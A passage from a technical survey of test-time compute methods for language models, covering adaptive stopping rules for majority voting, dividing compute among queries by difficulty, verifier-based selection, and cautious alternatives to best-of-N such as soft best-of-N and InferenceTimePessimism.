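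(1/2)^(v₁ + v₂) / ∫ *q*^v₁ (1 − *q*)^v₂ d*q* ≤ δ/(K − 1), with the integral taken from 0 to 1.

The left side compares how well an even split explains the votes with how well all possible splits explain them on average. The extra protection requires many more votes.

| Votes for the runner-up | Wald's test, probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 | Adaptive-consistency | PPR-1v1, two possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
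| 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| 10 | 16 | 19 | 29 |

*Votes the leading answer needs before the system stops, at a 5% error setting.*

Aggarwal and colleagues tested adaptive-consistency on 17 datasets with three models that are now long out of date. It used 3.3 times fewer candidates on average than a fixed budget, which was usually 40, and up to 7.9 times fewer. Average accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. They also extended voting to code by running the programs on test inputs and comparing their outputs, so two programs can agree even if their text differs.

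*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule. The system draws candidates in groups of five or eight and stops when every candidate in a group has the same answer. If no group is unanimous before the cap of 40 or 64 candidates, it takes a vote among all the candidates. With GPT-4, this reduced sampling by 34% on MATH and by 84% on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points for all three models tested. The reduction depends on how consistent the model's answers are. On MATH, GPT-4 used 42 of the 64 candidates on average, while Llama-2 7B rarely gave the same answer eight times in a row and used 62.

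Li and colleagues use a normal approximation to put the probability of stopping on an answer that isn't the most common at no more than 0.2% for a single group of eight candidates. If two answers are almost tied, the exact probability is close to 1/256, or 0.4%, for one group and about 3% over eight groups.

Unlike these rules, Huang and colleagues' method uses data on how the model's answers usually split on similar questions. For example, the data might show that the most common answer typically gets 50% of the votes and the next 30%, but not which answers those will be on a new question. After each candidate, the system calculates the probability that the current leader is the model's most common answer, and stops when this reaches 1 − δ. Calculating this exactly requires considering every way of matching the observed answers to the known percentages, and the number of ways grows factorially.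 Their shortcut is to track only the vote counts for the leader, the runner-up, and all other answers combined.

They prove that this shortcut loses nothing in the limit of very small δ. If the two most common answers have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the average number of candidates approaches

ln(1/δ) / ((*p*₁ − *p*₂) ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)),

the same as for the exact calculation. In the seating problem this is 9.8 ln(1/δ), while the best rule with no knowledge of the split needs 39.6 ln(1/δ), about four times as many. Tracking the runner-up matters when the system is unsure which split applies. A leader with half the votes is safe if the runner-up has 10% and unsafe if it has 48%.

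The shortcut's advantage is smaller at practical settings. In one simulation with a 95% setting, the shortcut used 12.4 candidates on average and adaptive-consistency used 24.6, but adaptive-consistency identified the most common answer more often. At settings where both identified it 97.8% of the time, the shortcut used 14% fewer candidates than adaptive-consistency (14.4 versus 16.7).

Huang and colleagues also tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They learned the typical splits from 70% of the questions and tested on the rest. At a 99% confidence level, the method used 22 to 32% fewer candidates than adaptive-consistency across three models, and accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.5 points. At 95%, it stopped after a single candidate with two of the models, because their first answer was the most common one more than 95% of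 the time. The confidence level is an average over questions, so the rule can meet it without checking whether a particular question is unusually hard.

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) aims for the answer that would win a vote among infinitely many candidates. Its stopping rule reserves a small weight for answers that haven't appeared yet, so it doesn't need a list of possible answers. The rule uses the vote counts to estimate the odds that the current leader would win the infinite vote, multiplies these odds by the number of different answers seen so far, and stops when the result passes a threshold. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the rule finds the winner with probability 1 as the threshold and the maximum number of candidates grow without limit. The theorem gives no error rate for a finite threshold.

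On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, was as accurate with an average of three candidates as with a fixed ten, and as accurate with about ten as with a fixed 100. The amount of generated text fell by a smaller proportion, because the rule stops early mainly on easy questions, which tend to have shorter answers.

### Agreement has no score to exploit

Voting selects the most common answer, which protects it from the proxy exploitation that affects best-of-N. In the earlier example, best-of-300 nearly always returned one of the polished failures that made up 1% of the programs. In a vote among 300 candidates, an equally rare wrong answer gets about three votes and almost certainly loses. Komiyama and colleagues make this case for voting and add that it needs no extra model.

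They also compared selection methods on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, with five candidates per problem from GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 76.3% |
| Three reward models | 79.8–80.0% |
| Model judge, in a tournament | 82.9% |
| Majority vote | 85.4% |
| Perfect selection | 91.0% |

The margins of error are two to three points, so voting clearly beat the reward models but may not have beaten the judge. Five candidates are also too few to show how the reward models would perform with hundreds, when selection is more likely to exploit their errors.

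Some newer rules combine votes with scores. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weighs answers by the model's confidence as well as their frequency, and reports up to 70% less computation than a full vote on GSM8K at the same accuracy. *CGES* uses confidence or reward-model scores to help when the correct answer is rare. A very high score can also help a rare wrong answer, so these methods give up some of voting's protection against such answers.

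### The most common answer can be wrong

The correct answer to the seating problem is 72. A single candidate is right 30% of the time, but a system that waits for a lead of six votes is right only 4.5% of the time, after generating 27 candidates. The sequential test works as intended, identifying the model's most common answer 95.5% of the time, but it does not measure whether that answer is correct.

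As the number of candidates grows, a vote's accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. On every other question, accuracy falls towards zero. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, or most common value. More candidates or a stricter stopping rule cannot raise it.

If the correct answer is the model's most likely answer, a vote quickly becomes more accurate as candidates are added. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) bounds the error of a vote among N candidates by (*m* − 1)e^(−NΔ²/2), where *m* is the number of possible answers and Δ is the correct answer's lead in probability over its closest rival. The correct answer can win with less than half the votes, because the wrong votes are often split among different answers. In Bay and Yearick's test on MATH-500,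 the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45%, although the model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems.

A benchmark usually contains both kinds of question, so average accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on half the questions. On the other half, it is right 45% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 55%.

| Candidates | First half | Second half | Average |
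|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 45% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 98% | 38% | 68% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 58% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

*Accuracy of a majority vote.*

With more candidates, the vote quickly gains accuracy on the first half of the questions, where the lead is large, and slowly loses accuracy on the second half, where the answers are nearly tied. Stopping before the vote settles can therefore sometimes improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that on CommonsenseQA the most common answer was correct 87.6% of the time, and one of the two most common was correct 93.3% of the time. They suggest that early stopping sometimes improves accuracy because it occasionally returns the runner-up. They leave open how to handle questions whose most common answer is wrong.

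Bay and Yearick recommend stopping after roughly as many candidates as there are effective answers, defined as 1/Σ*p*², where *p* is the probability of each answer. This is a poor guide when the top two answers are almost equally likely. With two answers at 51% and 49%, the effective number is two, but a vote needs nearly 7,000 candidates to find the more common one 95% of the time. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of candidates needed grows as one over the square of the gap between the top two answers' probabilities. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* finds that voting error over a whole dataset falls as a power law. Such a slow decline would be expected if some questions are almost tied.

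Adding a second model to the vote can change which answer is most common. On AIME 2025, Komiyama and colleagues estimated the accuracy of voting with unlimited samples at 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for a small Nemotron model. A weighted mixture of the two reached 93.3%, because the weaker model was right on some questions where the stronger one was usually wrong. Choosing the weights requires questions with known answers, which voting with a single model does not need.

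### Whether the votes are independent

The guarantees for these stopping rules assume independent candidates. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) examines what happens when candidates share some of their reasoning. For example, a system might save computation by generating one opening step and continuing it in twenty ways. If that step contains an error, all twenty candidates may agree on a wrong answer that the model would rarely give from a fresh start. Their agreement only shows which answer is most common after that opening step, which may differ from the most common answer overall.

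Separately generated candidates seem to avoid this. Bay and Yearick compared five sampling sessions on the same problems and found that the model's success rate on each problem hardly varied between sessions. The estimated correlation was 0.0007.

Their second limit, the correlation ceiling, is about measuring a model's accuracy on a benchmark, not choosing an answer. Results on the same question tend to match because some questions are easy and others hard. If the correlation between two results on the same question is ρ, then N candidates per question provide as much information about average accuracy as

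N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent results, which never exceeds 1/ρ. In the sample collections of Brown and colleagues, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 candidates for one question were worth about two independent results. A designer who wants to measure average accuracy should therefore add questions, not candidates. The ceiling doesn't limit how well a vote can identify the most common answer to a single question.

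### When the provider is paid per candidate

Companies that sell access to language models often charge by the amount of text generated. If the number of candidates depends on the query, a provider can profit by generating more than the stopping rule requires. Qiu and colleagues show that publishing the rule and the full sequence of answers doesn't prevent this, even though the user can then check that the provider stopped as soon as the rule allowed.

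Suppose the provider uses adaptive-consistency and the first four answers are all A. The rule requires it to stop, but it secretly draws a fifth answer and gets B. It then moves the B ahead of the last A and reports A, A, A, B, A. The model did generate all of these answers, but in this false order they never meet the stopping rule, because A needs six votes once B has one. The provider can keep going, and if the next two answers are both A, it charges for seven candidates instead of four. If the fifth answer had been A, the provider would have discarded it and reported the original four.

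Qiu and colleagues simulated this scheme by drawing from three small models' stored answers to three benchmarks. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Benchmark | Median extra answers | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 5 | 13.5 |
| GPQA | 0 | 17 | 22.8 |
| AIME | 5 | 63 | 101.0 |

Most queries offered little to gain, but a few allowed hundreds or thousands of extra answers. The most extra answers are possible when the top two answers have similar vote counts, because each extra vote for the runner-up means the leader needs more votes before the stopping rule applies again.

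These figures already assume an auditor who knows the scheme and tests each record for signs of it, with at most a 10% chance of accusing an honest provider. The dishonest provider can calculate the same test statistic and stop before it reaches the auditor's threshold. Making the audit stricter or more lenient had surprisingly little effect on the possible overcharge. An auditor who combines evidence from many queries would have a better chance of detecting the scheme, and secure hardware could confirm how a provider ran an open model. Qiu and colleagues show that the scheme is feasible, but present no evidence that any provider uses it. A fixed budget agreed in advance would remove this opportunity to overcharge, but it would also lose the savings from stopping early.

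## Give each query compute according to its difficulty

Stopping rules based on scores or votes treat each query separately. A service that answers many queries from one pool of compute must also decide how to divide the pool, because each candidate it generates for one query leaves less compute for the others. If it could predict how much each query would gain from another candidate, it could divide the pool in advance and still generate all the candidates in parallel.

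### Where the next candidate gains most

Let *p* be a query's solve rate, the probability that a single candidate is correct, and suppose a perfect verifier finds a correct candidate whenever there is one. Another candidate helps only if the first N all fail and the new one succeeds, so it adds

*p*(1 − *p*)^N

to the chance of solving the query. This gain shrinks with every candidate, so a small gain never stands in front of a larger one. The best division of a budget therefore takes the largest available gain at each step until the budget runs out.

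Suppose three queries have solve rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01. The first candidate for each adds 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01 to its chance of being solved, and the second adds 0.09, 0.21 and 0.0099. The table compares the best division of candidates with an equal split and with a common rule that gives each query enough candidates for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. Without the cap, that rule would give the queries 2, 9 and 299 candidates.

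| Budget and rule | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.01 | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, equal split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.80 |
| 12, aim for 95% | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.87 |
| 12, largest gain | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 120, equal split | 40 | 40 | 40 | 2.33 |
| 120, aim for 95% | 2 | 9 | 109 | 2.62 |
| 120, largest gain | 3 | 13 | 104 | 2.64 |

Whether a query is too hard to be worth attempting depends partly on the budget. With 12 candidates, the easy query gets two, which are almost certain to solve it. The middle query gets the other ten, because a few attempts at the hard one would probably all fail. With 120 candidates, the middle query is almost certain to be solved too, so most of the budget goes to the hard one.

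Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, gives the general solution, which closely resembles results from the 1950s on searching for lost objects. Write *r* = −ln(1 − *p*), so that N candidates all fail with probability e^(−*r*N). At the best division, every query that gets any candidates has the same marginal gain, λ, and therefore

N = ln(*r*/λ)/*r*.

Queries with *r* below λ get no compute. The allocation is largest at *r* = eλ and falls for easier queries. A larger total budget lowers λ, which moves the peak towards harder queries.

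With an imperfect verifier and accept/reject sampling, the gain from one more candidate becomes *a*(1 − *s*)^N in the earlier notation. This gain still shrinks steadily, so the same procedure works, but extra candidates help hard queries much less. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, 104 candidates for the hardest query yield a correct answer 8% of the time, compared with 65% under a perfect verifier. The rate is even lower if the verifier errs more on hard queries. Under best-of-N, the gain can turn negative and later recover, so giving each new candidate to the query with the largest next gain no longer guarantees the best division of compute.

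### The first experiments

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave every question the same budget and varied how the system spent it. They had a version of Google's PaLM 2 answer 500 MATH questions 2,048 times each and sorted the questions into five equal groups by solve rate. For each group and budget, they found the best search method on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. With 16 generations, the chosen methods came close to the accuracy of best-of-64. In a second experiment, where the model could revise its own answers, 64 generations beat best-of-256.

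Grouping the questions by the verifier's average score, which requires no answer key, worked nearly as well at small budgets. But both savings exclude the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per question, eight times the largest budget.

Snell and colleagues measured accuracy against the true answers at budgets from 4 to 256. On the two easiest groups, accuracy fell as the budget grew when they used beam search, which scores partial solutions and extends only the best ones. Some of the solutions it selected ended in repetitive filler, and others had only one or two steps. Accuracy did not fall with best-of-N, but their version adds up the scores of candidates with the same final answer, so it is partly a vote. They had also abandoned an earlier verifier because even best-of-N exploited it easily.

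Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, varied the number of candidates per query. They trained a small predictor on the language model's internal state after it reads a query and before it writes anything. The predictor estimates the gain from each further candidate, and the system allocates candidates first to the queries with the largest estimated gains.

On mathematics problems, this method needed 25 to 50% fewer candidates than an equal split at average budgets of eight or more. On programming problems, it did worse than an equal split at high budgets. The model never solved half of those problems, and small prediction errors on them wasted many candidates. If the predictor gives an impossible problem a 1% chance of success, another attempt at it looks more valuable than the eleventh candidate for the middle query in the table, and this remains a valuable-looking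 use of compute for dozens of attempts. A second version grouped queries with similar predictions and gave every query in a group the same budget. It beat the equal split throughout.

Neither experiment could have detected proxy exploitation, because coverage and the expected highest reward-model score never fall as N grows. For mathematics and code, Damani and colleagues measured coverage, counting a query as solved if any candidate was correct. For chat, where the saving was at most 10% on ordinary queries, they measured quality with the same reward model that picked the answer. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) also counts a question as solved if any response is correct.

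### When hard queries should get less

Many later methods give harder queries more compute. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing compute among inputs and found at least 13 that give the hardest inputs the most attempts, without making an exception for hopeless ones. To measure the effect, Bae replayed stored answers, mostly from Brown and colleagues' collections, at an average of 16 candidates per problem. Every rule received the true solve rates, so none could fail because of a poor difficulty estimate. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement the 95% rule achieved.

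| Problems and model | Average solve rate | Best possible gain over equal split | Share achieved by the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 points | 2% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

The three-query example shows the same pattern, with the 95% rule capturing 44% of the possible gain at the small budget and 93% at the large one. Bae also measures coverage, so the user gets all of these gains only if the verifier is perfect.

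If the verifier can check answers as they arrive, the system can drop solved problems and only has to choose which unsolved problem to try next. Taking turns is optimal when no information distinguishes the problems. Bae tested whether better information helps, using Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible solve rate at random for each problem and attempts the one with the highest draw. With records of how a related model had done on the same problems, this method raised the share of MATH problems that Pythia-1.4B solved from 14% to 27%.

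Information that was easier to get helped far less. Gemini and Claude rated the difficulty of the same problems from the text alone. Their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the solve rates of Llama-3-70B but at most 0.4 with those of the Pythia models, where using the ratings gained at most 1.7 points. A strong model's ratings apparently predict which problems are hard for other strong models, but not which ones a weak model will fail. On an easy set of problems, using even good records did harm. Taking turns solved 91.0% of the problems, and Thompson sampling solved 4.2 points fewer because it withheld attempts from the few still unsolved. Mixing the records with the average solve rate removed most or all of this loss.

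Bae also added verifier errors. Wrongly rejecting 20% of correct answers had little effect, but wrongly accepting 2% of incorrect ones removed about 40% of the benefit on hard problems, and wrongly accepting 5% removed almost all of it. Most of the hopeless problems then left the pool with a wrong answer, regardless of how the system divided its attempts.

### Predicting difficulty for a new query

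New queries have no such records, so recent methods use the model's internal state instead. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) estimates whether a question is hard from a single pass over it, and draws extra candidates only if it is. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a separate small predictor to sort queries into three groups, then gives less compute to those that look easy or unsolvable and more to those that look hard but solvable. This allocation is close to the shape of the optimal rule.

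*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such predictions work using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems, a simple linear predictor reached 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly and 0.64 when it reasoned at length, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. Prediction is therefore weakest when each candidate takes the most compute. A more flexible predictor recovered most of the lost AUROC but was much worse than the linear one at predicting exact solve rates.

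A predictor can reach an AUROC in this range without any information about the model's reasoning on the answer being judged. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) predicted whether a DeepSeek-R1 answer was correct from the results of the model's *other* attempts at the same problem, usually just one. Over 192,315 answers, this reached an AUROC of 0.873, while papers report 0.79 to 0.95 for predictors that read the model's internal state. Those predictors may mostly be detecting which problems are hard. That is enough to divide a budget between queries, but it doesn't help choose between candidates for one query, which all share the same difficulty. A system answering a new query can't use the simpler method, because it doesn't know whether its other attempts were correct.

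### Choosing the model as well as the number

A hard query may need a stronger model more than it needs extra candidates from a weak one. *UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) presents a system that picks, for each query, one of six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a search method with up to 64 parallel branches. The system learns from a reward that combines correctness, the verifier's score and the compute used. It favours options that have done well on similar queries or have rarely been tried.

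After 50 warm-up problems, UniScale answered 160 competition mathematics problems. When the payoff put most weight on quality, it got 57.4% right, compared with 52.9% for choosing at random from the same 168 options. Using only the smallest model and varying the search gave 48.1%, and varying only the model gave 47.9%. Picking the best option for each problem in hindsight gave 68.1%, but with so many options, this also counts answers that were right by luck.

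These accuracies measure true correctness. The payoff also depends on it, so the system needs to learn after each query whether its answer was right, which most live services never find out. The experiments also didn't test whether larger searches lowered accuracy. They might have, because the verifier's scores varied more on wrong answers (standard deviation 0.29) than on correct ones (0.18). In Yano and colleagues' model, a wider spread on wrong answers eventually makes best-of-N worse, though the model assumes Gaussian scores and these scores cannot exceed 1.

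### Reading several candidates together

The verifiers described so far score each candidate alone, ignoring what the other candidates reveal about the query. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small verifier that takes as input the language model's internal representations of up to 64 candidates at once, along with how many of them agree. Unlike a vote, it can learn from labelled examples to recognise when agreement is misleading. It judges 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, while a language model comparing them in writing takes about 130 seconds.

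The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The candidates come from a small DeepSeek model that gets 41.1% right with a single answer.

| Selection method | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| Same verifier, reading one candidate at a time | 46.8% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| Verifier reading all candidates together | 47.5% | 51.5% | 53.7% |

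The middle row shows a loss of 2.7 points from extra candidates, measured against true answers, which is well outside the variation between training runs. Reading the candidates together prevented this loss, at least up to 64 candidates. Verifiers that read candidates separately do not always cause a loss, since the score with a simpler verifier of this kind rose slightly in the same experiment, from 50.4% to 51.1%.

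This verifier can also end a search early when candidates are generated in parallel. The system runs 64 chains of reasoning at once, and whenever a chain reaches the word "Wait", it prompts that chain for a provisional answer. All the chains stop once the verifier gives any answer a high enough score. On MATH, this matched the best accuracy of the one-at-a-time verifiers with less than half the generated text. The system therefore uses little compute on queries that soon produce a high-scoring answer, and it doesn't have to predict their difficulty.

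### Longer reasoning or more candidates

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, so a system can also spend compute on making a single chain longer. Whether this works better than generating more candidates depends heavily on the verifier. Suppose a short chain is right 30% of the time, and a chain four times as long is right 60% of the time. For the same compute as one long chain, the system could generate four short candidates and return the first one the verifier accepts.

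| How the system spends the compute | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| One long chain, no verifier | 60% |
| Four short chains, perfect verifier | 76% |
| Four short chains, verifier accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong answers | 64% |
| Four short chains, judge with the error rates Iyengar measured | 43% |

A longer chain of revisions improves the candidate, whereas extra candidates help only if the verifier can tell them apart. The best split between the two also depends on the query. Snell and colleagues divided 128 generations between revising answers and generating new ones. Easy questions did best with revision alone, probably because the first answer was already close. Hard questions did best with a mixture.

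Continuing to work on an answer can also make it worse. When their model revised a correct answer, the result was wrong about 38% of the time, so they used a vote or a verifier to choose from the whole sequence instead of returning the last revision. Long chains are also more often wrong in Lugoloobi and colleagues' data, but this is weaker evidence that the extra length causes errors, because GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that people find hard, even those it solves reliably. Harder problems would have more wrong answers at any length.

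Larger comparisons have found no strategy that is always best. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), the best strategy depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*. The models fell into two groups that differed in how the quality of their reasoning changed with its length and the problem's difficulty. Performance kept rising with compute when the best strategy was used at each budget, but an individual strategy can get worse even while that combined curve rises.

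Some models let the developer set the amount of reasoning directly. GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high settings. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, with a vote among five answers, moving from low to medium raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 86.6% to 91.4%, and moving to high added only 0.6 points more. They therefore chose the setting separately for each query. Their system treats the three settings and two smaller models as five options, predicts the chance of success with each, and picks the one with the highest value of

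predicted success − λ × cost.

This is the marginal-gain rule again, with λ as the weight on cost. A higher setting is worthwhile only if it raises predicted success by more than λ times the extra cost. On MATH, the system matched the high setting's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On GSM8K, it sent queries to a small mathematics model that was right 94.5% of the time for $0.34, while the high setting was right 94.4% of the time for $2.40. Accuracy was measured against the true answers, but every option used exactly five candidates, so the tests could not show whether generating more would have lowered it.

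A difficulty prediction made before the model starts can't use anything the model finds while reasoning. *DyCon* (2026) instead estimates difficulty during the reasoning chain from the model's internal state, and uses the estimate to control the chain's length. The internal state also indicates how much reasoning remains. If a problem that looked hard at first looks easier once the model has found the key step, the system can shorten the rest of the chain.

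## Keep sampling but choose more cautiously

Under best-of-N, an extra candidate can do harm only because the system must return the highest-scoring one. A system that could reject a top-scoring candidate that looked suspicious could generate as many candidates as its compute budget allowed. The argument for this view has three premises.

1. The system keeps every candidate and can return any of them.
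2. For each candidate, it can calculate the expected true quality given everything it has observed, including the other candidates' scores.
3. It returns the candidate with the highest expected true quality.

Drawing one more candidate cannot lower the expected quality of such a system's answer, because the system can always return the answer it would have returned anyway and switches only when that raises expected quality. If quality does fall as N grows, the selection rule is at fault, and stopping early limits the damage without fixing the rule. Such a system might still stop to save compute, but proxy exploitation would no longer be a reason to stop.

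In the earlier example, 20% of programs are correct and the top-scoring 1% are polished failures. Best-of-N succeeds 83% of the time with 14 candidates and 37% with 100. With accurate information about the top 1%, a system could reject those programs and would fail only when it had drawn no correct program. It would succeed 96% of the time with 14 candidates and almost always with 100.

Premise 2 requires more than the average relationship between score and quality. Suppose a verifier gives every candidate a 1 or a 2, and candidates that score 1 are correct half the time. On half of all queries, 50% of candidates score 2 and all of these are correct. On the other half, 10% score 2 and all of these are wrong. Averaged over queries, a candidate that scores 2 has an 83% chance of being correct, so a system using that average returns one whenever it can. It is right 60% of the time with one candidate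 sampled, 65% with three and 53% with twenty. A system that also counted the 2s could distinguish the two kinds of query, and its accuracy would rise towards 75% as it sampled more.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have studied a related problem. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three projects are all worth zero and each is estimated with a random error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen project is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. This gap shrinks as the projects' true values move further apart, which remained true after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations.

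A system that accepts or rejects one candidate at a time has the same problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a model worse by 1 unit, where the measurement of that effect has a random error with standard deviation 1. If the system accepts the change only when it appears to help, the measurements of accepted changes are too high by 1.53 units on average, so the harmful change appears to improve the model by about half a unit.

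The remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected before measuring, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism". *SAGE* (2026) does this when improving prompts automatically, using the same formula that Skufca and ben-Avraham use to correct a candidate's score for error.

Shrinking every score toward the average by the same factor removes the forecast's bias but leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so the system returns the same answer as before. That answer may be worse than its original score suggested and still be the best choice available. The optimizer's curse alone therefore doesn't explain why quality falls as N grows. The order changes only if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1. One candidate scores 3 above average, with an error of standard deviation 2, and another scores 2 above average, with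 an error of standard deviation 0.5. After shrinkage, their estimated values are 0.6 and 1.6 above average, so the system should return the second.

### Whether the expectation is available

You can't tell from the scores alone how reliable an extreme score is. In the earlier table of error types, an answer with the same high score was almost certainly right under one kind of error and almost certainly wrong under another. A system that assumed the first kind when its verifier made the second would be most confident in the answers that were most often wrong.

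Labels help only when the budget is no larger than the pool of labelled candidates, so Gui and colleagues advise designers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the pool's size. Premise 2 is therefore realistic for moderate budgets with plenty of labels, and a rule for stopping on expected true quality would need those same labels. It is unrealistic for very large budgets, where the argument would matter most.

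Most of the methods below don't require the true expectation. They assume that a verifier is more reliable on answers the model gives often than on rare ones, so they limit how far selection can depart from the model's usual answers.

### Softer versions of best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces best-of-N's rule of always returning the top-scoring candidate with a random choice weighted by score. The system draws N candidates and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to e^(*r*/τ), where *r* is the candidate's score and τ is a temperature. A temperature near zero gives nearly the same result as best-of-N, while a very high temperature makes all the candidates about equally likely to be chosen.

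With the temperature τ fixed, the distribution of the selected answer converges as N grows. In the limit, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(*r*/τ) and rescaled. This limit has the highest average score of any distribution equally close to the model's own, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Extra candidates eventually stop affecting the selection, so they stop doing harm. Convergence can take many candidates at low temperatures, however. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence from the limit is at most sinh²(1/(2τ))/N. Bringing that bound down to 0.1 takes 14 candidates when τ is 0.5 and about 55,000 when τ is 0.1.

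Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and the temperature. Khalaf and colleagues proposed Best-of-Poisson to reduce them to one. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. The winner's rank *u* then has density (μ*u* + 1)e^(μ(*u* − 1)). If scores are spread evenly, the KL divergence from the model's own distribution is within 0.007 of the smallest possible for the same average score.

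That is near-optimal for the proxy score but does not guarantee true quality. As μ grows, the winner comes from higher ranks, and Khalaf and colleagues prove that Best-of-Poisson can over-optimise just as best-of-N can. In the polished-failure example, Best-of-Poisson succeeds with probability 0.99e^(−0.01μ) − 0.79e^(−0.21μ). This peaks at 82% with 15 candidates on average and falls to 37% with 100, almost exactly like best-of-N. Preventing this decline depends on choosing μ well, which Khalaf and colleagues do with HedgeTune and labelled data.

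### InferenceTimePessimism

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues set the number of candidates and the amount of caution separately. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, controls caution with a parameter β and works in three steps.

1. Draw N candidates, score them, and find the cutoff λ at which the weights max((*r* − λ)/β, 0) average 1.
2. Go through a second set of N candidates, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight. The scale is such that a candidate with the highest possible score always passes.
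3. Return the first candidate that passes, or a random one if none does.

A candidate that scores below the cutoff never passes, and above the cutoff its chance of passing rises linearly with its score. Under soft best-of-N, a candidate's chance of being chosen rises exponentially with its score, so a slightly higher score increases that chance much more.

Suppose that for one query, 60% of candidates are ordinary failures that score 0.2, 30% are correct and score 0.8, and 10% are polished failures that score 1. With β at 0.2, the cutoff is 0.35. The method accepts every polished failure, 69% of the correct answers and none of the ordinary failures.

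| Rule, with unlimited candidates | Correct | Polished failure | Ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Best-of-N | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-N, τ = 0.3 | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.2 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Accept the first score above 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

A plain threshold does best here because, above 0.5, candidates with higher scores tend to be worse. If higher scores indicated better candidates across the whole range, InferenceTimePessimism would make some use of them, unlike the threshold.

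The theory behind the method uses a coverage coefficient, which differs from coverage as defined earlier. This coefficient, *C*, is the ratio of an answer's probability under the selection rule to its probability under the model, averaged over the answers the rule returns. It is 1 for a random choice. In the example, it is 2.6 for InferenceTimePessimism and 10 for best-of-N. If ε is the verifier's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary candidates, the verifier's average error on the selected answers is at most √*C* times ε, so a smaller *C* puts a tighter limit on this error.

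The same coefficient also limits what any method can achieve. If an ideal selector would return a random correct answer, and 1% of candidates are correct, its coefficient *C* is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method falls short of the ideal by at least √*C* × ε/4 on some problem. With *C* = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many candidates the system draws.

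InferenceTimePessimism comes within a constant factor of this limit. Once N is large enough, roughly the maximum score divided by β, its shortfall is at most a constant times

√*C* × ε + β*C* + ε²/β.

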